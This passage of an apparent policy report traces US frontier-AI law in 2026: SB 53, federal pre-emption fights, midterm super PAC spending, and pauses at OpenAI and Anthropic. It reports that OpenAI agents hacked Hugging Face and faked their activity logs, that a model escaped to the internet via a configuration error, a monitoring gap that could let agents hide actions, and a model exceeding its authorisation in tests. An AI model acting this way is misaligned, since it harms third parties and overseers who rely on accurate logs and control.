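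OpenAI's safety framework linked that level to safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the new law. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined high cyber ability with the capacity to work by itself for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

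This complaint would have had no legal force a year earlier, when a developer's framework was only a promise. It also showed how much discretion SB 53 leaves to the developer, which writes the rule, decides whether a model meets its conditions, and can later explain what the rule meant. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced any penalty over the release.

### The hack that nobody had to report

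A more serious test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned of the hack because the companies involved chose to disclose it.

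The changes of September 2025 help to explain this. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like the fourth kind of incident the law lists, but deception counts only if it also raises the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027, and that summary will not name the companies.

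Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about the reporting requirement, because the bill counted it as an incident when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Calvin argued that audits could have led to better precautions, but an auditor might well have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

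The company would at least not have controlled audits under SB 1047. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the hack, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack very probably caused the change of position, and it came when OpenAI was already tightening its own monitoring. The proposal would thus again have written into law something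 the company was doing, while requiring its rivals to do the same.

### California sues under older laws

Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), also lists his office's earlier work on AI, including investigations, legal advice and letters to companies, but does not mention a case under SB 53.

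On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a legal doctrine covering activities that endanger the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety precautions and tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. His office called the hack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

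The suit could force much larger changes than SB 53 can. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, and he seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

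No court has ruled on these claims, and it may be hard to apply nuisance law to a hack by an AI agent. But two laws written long before frontier AI have given Attorney General Bonta a way to challenge how OpenAI tests its models, although the law written to regulate frontier AI did not require a report. He didn't need to wait for a new statute, which is one reason campaigners who petition officials can sometimes get results faster than those who write bills.

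### Do companies shape these laws to suit themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research.

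The history of SB 53 gives this objection a good deal of support. Legislators removed audits and cut the penalty by 90% to satisfy opponents, and the rules that survived were close to what the leading companies already did. Another problem is that the experts who advise the state often go on to work for the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, discloses that Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group and helped to write the guide, has since joined Anthropic, and that one of the guide's advisers has joined OpenAI. That doesn't mean either of them gave biased advice, but the state can turn to few experts who have no prospect of working for an AI company.

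Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a company's approval is weak evidence against a law. Anthropic told legislators that without such rules, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A careful developer can sincerely want its rivals to face the duties it has already accepted, and the public gains if they do. SB 53 also lacks a classic sign of capture, a rule that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and the trade associations objected to that exemption. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with far fewer resources, as evidence that small developers can be dangerous too.

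The industry's influence therefore shows more clearly in what it got legislators to remove than in what they kept. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and the industry then opposed a much weaker bill until legislators weakened it further. These two years of resistance make it unlikely that the companies wanted a law of their own design. Most of them seem to have preferred no state law and then settled for one they found tolerable.

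### Do weak laws use up the will for strong ones?

A weak law can let politicians say they have dealt with a problem. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the vetoed bill after the hack, his spokesperson said he had since signed SB 53. Yet Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. New York offers stronger evidence for this objection, because its legislature had already passed tougher rules, and California's law gave New York's governor a milder text to replace them with.

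But SB 1047 had failed completely, so campaigners in California had no stronger alternative to SB 53. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. It has already done so once, though not in the way intended. Because SB 53 set a threshold for reports, a state official had to admit publicly that the most serious AI incident so far fell below it, and legislators could see exactly which definition to change.

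Illinois's audits and California's bills of September 2026 also suggest that the political will for regulation remains. But that summer's hack and warnings from inside the industry probably did more than SB 53 to sustain it in California, and the state might have acted even without SB 53. A weak state law would do more lasting damage if Congress adopted it as the national standard and barred states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its criticism of SB 53 in November 2025 to argue against that outcome.

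## The fight over federal pre-emption and the 2026 elections

Congress can pass a law that overrides every state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. For companies that dislike the rules in California, New York and Illinois, this would be much simpler than fighting each state in turn. Since 2025 the AI industry and its allies have sought pre-emption from Congress and the president, and have spent heavily to help elect candidates who might support it.

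### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most other legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes. The Senate's version instead made some federal broadband money conditional on states not regulating AI.

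Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws that protect young people online. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, wanted to keep a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She agreed on a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender, but soon withdrew her support.

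On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, so the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Advocates of frontier safety could hardly have won this vote alone. They benefited because the ban also threatened laws that protect children, musicians and consumers, and the defenders of those laws had more Republican allies.

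### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to do by executive order some of what Congress had refused to do. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money in a federal broadband programme. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

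Colorado is the best example of a state that retreated. xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The suits probably added to the pressure to weaken the act, but Colorado had already postponed it in 2025 because the state's own politicians had doubts about it. The 2024 act mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring, rather than catastrophic risk.

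In Utah, the administration opposed a bill that did concern frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections much like California's. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The dispute did not seem to hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

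Other states continued to pass AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, but by late November neither this argument nor the task force had led to a court ruling. So far, the order has most clearly affected states that were still deciding what to pass.

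### Two networks of political money

The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum and using it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation and reward potential allies in both parties. Much of the effect should come from fear, since a legislator who sees a colleague lose her seat may drop a bill even if no one spends money against him.

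The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans, whose donations had started the ChatGPT boycott, were also among its largest donors.

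Public First, which started a few months later, wants stricter rules. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go towards elections. Such a gift can still help with campaigning, because paying for an organisation's other work can free up money from other donors.

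The industry's case for one rulebook is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a debate in December 2026 that states might define AI products differently and that conflicting rules would burden small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

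The argument is reasonable for small firms that sell AI products across the country, but it is weaker for frontier safety laws. These put their main duties on a few very large companies, and the New York and California laws are now much alike. Public First's supporters see state laws as the only binding rules of this kind in the country, so a company that got them removed before Congress replaced them would face none.

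Critics object that Anthropic, a frontier developer, is paying for rules that would bind its rivals. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic does have something to gain. If it already spends money on safety tests and its competitors don't, a law requiring the tests would raise their costs more than its own.

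But the rules would apply to Anthropic too, and California's law largely exempts newcomers. Leading the Future's donors also have a lot of money at stake, and we can't judge whether a rule is good for the public from a company's interest in it. A more serious worry is that a developer's money may determine which safety measures get political support. Both networks are "unabashed promoters of AI", according to NDTV Profit, so campaigners who want to halt frontier development can't expect much help from either.

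### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

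Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores, the author of a state AI law, and it succeeded, although the other side spent nearly twice as much. It is hard to say whether the group's spending decided the result, because Lasher was a strong candidate in his own right. He also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat will still be held by someone who agrees with Bores about AI.

The race also weakened donors' support for Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reported that Greg Brockman, who had already given $25 million, backed out of giving another $25 million amid "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. QuitGPT's boycott had drawn attention to his politics, but the report attributes his decision to OpenAI's staff, who had also pressed the company over the Pentagon contract. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

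Bores's defeat also mobilised AI safety advocates. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that began in June, was explicitly meant to counter groups like Leading the Future (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In October Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter of demands, warning them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Guardrails Action was using Fairshake's method against the industry, but with far less money.

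Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates who lost, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Two races are too few to show that the group's threats work, especially since Flint was a Republican running in a very bad year for his party.

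### What the money bought in November

Published totals for AI spending in the 2026 midterms differ by tens of millions of dollars because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, counted by Tech Influence Watch | Stan |
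| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries, from federal records | Sledge |
| $27.38 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | UA.News |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending on the general election | Stan |

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the $79 million Tech Influence Watch found. Part of the gap is probably spending outside races for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First also passed $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws, and trackers may treat transfers like this differently from direct spending. The $79 million figure is better for comparing congressional races, and the larger one better reflects how much the networks paid out in total. Both are well below the more than $445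 million that Musk put into the elections.

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won by the time of NDTV Profit's count, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. These percentages are very weak evidence of which network was more effective. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway, so its win rate mainly reflects whom it chose to support.

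The spending may still have bought goodwill, because a member who did not need the money may remember who gave it. But that goodwill isn't reliable. Donalds ended up supporting state AI rules that the network's donors opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

Public First helped elect people who are likely to write AI laws. Wiener is going to the House, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who was soon working on a federal safety bill. Most of the candidates it backed who lost close races were Republicans, which is a problem for a network that hopes to make regulation a bipartisan cause.

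Leading the Future's allies spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other contested general election. In the final weeks, the network's Republican super PAC and Building the Future, a new and closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. NDTV Profit attributes only $4.1 million to the network, perhaps because it counts Building the Future differently. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

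### Did voters punish the industry?

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Miller and colleagues described the Democrats' victory as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. There is good evidence that voters were angry about AI, but much less evidence that this anger decided elections or that they were voting about the safety of frontier models.

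In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. According to other accounts of the same poll, the question covered both AI and data centres. If so, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about rogue AI agents could have given the same answer.

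Voters could also call several issues major, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that most Republicans who objected to data centres still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. Those voters may also have preferred Democrats for other reasons.

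Voters' views were much clearer when they voted on data centres directly. A count by Ballotpedia and CNBC found 41 local measures in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio had 21 of them, and some were advisory votes with no legal force. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost even though he had switched sides and announced a halt to new data-centre permits. Voters may not have believed him, or they may have had other reasons to remove him.

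Republicans lost nearly all the close races, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the national swing. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If voters had punished candidates for opposing AI regulation, Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than those supported by Leading the Future. Stan cites a tally of the closest races showing that most Republicans lost, whichever network had supported them. Party seems to explain these results better than AI policy does.

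The networks' caution also leaves few races in which to test the claim that voters rejected their money. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The final share was probably a little higher, since some of the money for Graham came late. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs avoided these races because they had realised how unpopular AI was. If the observers were right, public anger did constrain the industry, but mostly before election day.

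In any case, legislators may act on what they believe happened. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028.

### From a ceiling to a floor

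The argument in Congress has since moved from whether to pre-empt state laws to what kind of pre-emption to adopt. A federal ceiling would stop states from going beyond the federal law, while a federal floor would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower than the draft it grew out of. That draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the suspension. One of them, Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Act would stop states from adding duties for frontier developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in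 California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November, about two weeks after the election, Trahan published an outline that turned this ceiling into a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power is much closer to what safety advocates want than anything in the state laws, though the secretary would have to be willing to use it.

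Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, released their own outline the same day. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It too would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

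A federal floor raises practical problems. A state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but set lower penalties, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was "more protective". A floor also gives companies much less of what they want, because they would still face different rules in different states. Advocates who insist on a floor protect state laws but give up their best offer to the industry, which might accept stricter federal duties in return for a single rulebook.

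Some members want to act sooner. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January 2027, hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The incident that prompted the bill, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

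Other proposals go much further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a public charter to operate, and Congress would have to approve the charters of those worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). After the election, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing more than $1 million.

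None of these proposals will be easy to pass. By early December, legislators had not agreed on the core of a bill or on pre-emption, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Incoming committee chairs were resisting a special committee on AI that might take over some of their work. With 56 senators, the Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

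After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation about the Senate's 60-vote rule. A bill to override state laws would normally face it too. If Congress does nothing, frontier developers avoid new federal duties but remain subject to the state laws they have spent two years trying to remove. More state laws may follow, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

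The administration still prefers self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reported that, after a White House meeting in early December, the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee that will judge whether they are keeping the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

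## The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, while legislators were still debating what to require of frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. No earlier concession came as close to the slower development that many campaigners want. But it is hard to say who or what caused these changes, because they came during months of security incidents, warnings from staff, lawsuits and, in Anthropic's case, preparations to sell shares to the public.

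| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Summer | Employees publish a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some training |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 16 September | Twenty organisations write to the Senate |
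| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another incident |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it has delayed training a model |
| 12 November | Four non-profits sue to stop new models |
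| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publicly announces the delay |

### What each company stopped

The August pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

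OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India dated the breach to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI did not announce the end of the pause until 23 October.

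During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It also barred internet access. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when The Straits Times reported the claim.

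GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI kept launching other products, including GPT-6 Cyber in early November, according to a headline beside Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge dataset. The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work, in addition to dozens of engineers who have already moved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the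 lost time.

Amodei called a delay of six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). For example, a six-week delay would use up half of a company's hypothetical three-month lead over its nearest rival.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes.

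When Anthropic paused in November, it was no longer committed to doing so, because nine months earlier it had withdrawn its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It also decides when the pause ends.

### The chief executives ask to be slowed down

Employees asked for a slower pace before most of their chief executives did, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

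Amodei had not always thought so. He dismisses the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause as premature, because the models of that time could not act coherently enough to be dangerous or to be worth studying for such dangers. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The hack did little tangible damage, but he feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more.

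Amodei proposed three steps, summarised in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Developers would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to their offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and let them publish what they found. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. Governments would then seek a worldwide agreement, above all with China. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended halt. A model that reached a given level of ability could go no further until its developer had evidence that it was safe.

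Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Public agreements among rivals carry legal risk, and four subscribers soon sued over this one.

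OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's first essay. On 30 November, hours after his second, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved. According to Yicai, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future. They did not say where the limit should be now, at least in the published summaries, so it is hard to tell whether it would stop anything OpenAI plans to do.

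### Why the companies paused

The incidents are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The company gave the September breach as its reason, stopped within days, spent the pause looking for ways its agents might escape, and restarted once it had fixed those it found. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to please critics, it would not have needed to focus so closely on one kind of failure. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fits this explanation, since a model that exceeds its authority in tests could cause the next incident.

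By contrast, Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay, and that the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard. The summer's events probably still influenced the decision, because he had named the Hugging Face hack as a reason to slow down. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, reports that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, before the hack. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic was therefore willing to delay a release for safety before the summer.

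Employees very probably added to the pressure at both companies. OpenAI's staff had already helped change the Pentagon contract and Greg Brockman's political giving. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic whistleblower, warned that AI could kill everyone, and in October David Robinson, a safety official who had resigned from OpenAI, described the danger as much larger than a nuclear meltdown, Common Dreams reported.

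Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this and likes the idea, but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit. Thezvi also thinks that racing to build powerful AI to set a good example encourages everyone else to race.

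Neither company has said that its staff forced a pause, and the staff's influence would be hard to measure separately because the incidents alarmed researchers and managers at the same time. The researchers also often had to explain what had gone wrong.

The dates are evidence against fear of regulators as the main cause of OpenAI's August pause, but not against fear of liability. The pause came before Florida asked a judge to put OpenAI's new models under outside oversight, before California served its subpoena, and before the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) credits Axios with reporting the October date. However, OpenAI already had reason to expect lawsuits because its agents had just broken into someone else's computers, and California's legislators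 were already holding a hearing on the hack on 10 August.

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the September pause when responding to Florida's motion. This shows that the pause was useful in OpenAI's defence, but it is weak evidence that the motion caused the pause.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The elections of 3 November and the non-profits' suit of 12 November therefore can't have caused the delay, although Anthropic may have expected Congress to become more hostile.

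There is very little evidence that customers caused any of the pauses. Gary Marcus did not call for a boycott over frontier safety until September, after the first pauses, and the subscribers who went to court objected to a slowdown. Business customers have reason to worry about agents that leave their test environments. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but none is reported to have demanded a pause or taken its business elsewhere.

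### Could a pause be good for business?

Sceptics think the pauses served the companies' commercial interests. Tech Trenches makes this case against Anthropic, which announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The prospectus had described the delay as a risk to investors, but the essay presented it as evidence of leadership on safety. The products that bring in revenue stayed on schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models ten days before the share sale. Outsiders never saw the original plan to start training in November and cannot check when it begins.

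The blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the blog says the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because a stock index company was adding Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy. The week before, the shares had fallen below the $83 at which Anthropic sold them, according to UNN.

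Commercial interest explains the publicity better than it explains the delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, and its new investors want it to release models quickly. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce revenue. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that pausing hurt their competitive position, though companies that want credit for pausing have good reason to say this.

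Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting its model weights against theft and fixing more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. This work serves both safety and profit, because the weights would be dangerous if stolen and are also the company's most valuable property. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it Anthropic would have done for its own protection alone.

### The accord: a first step or a way out?

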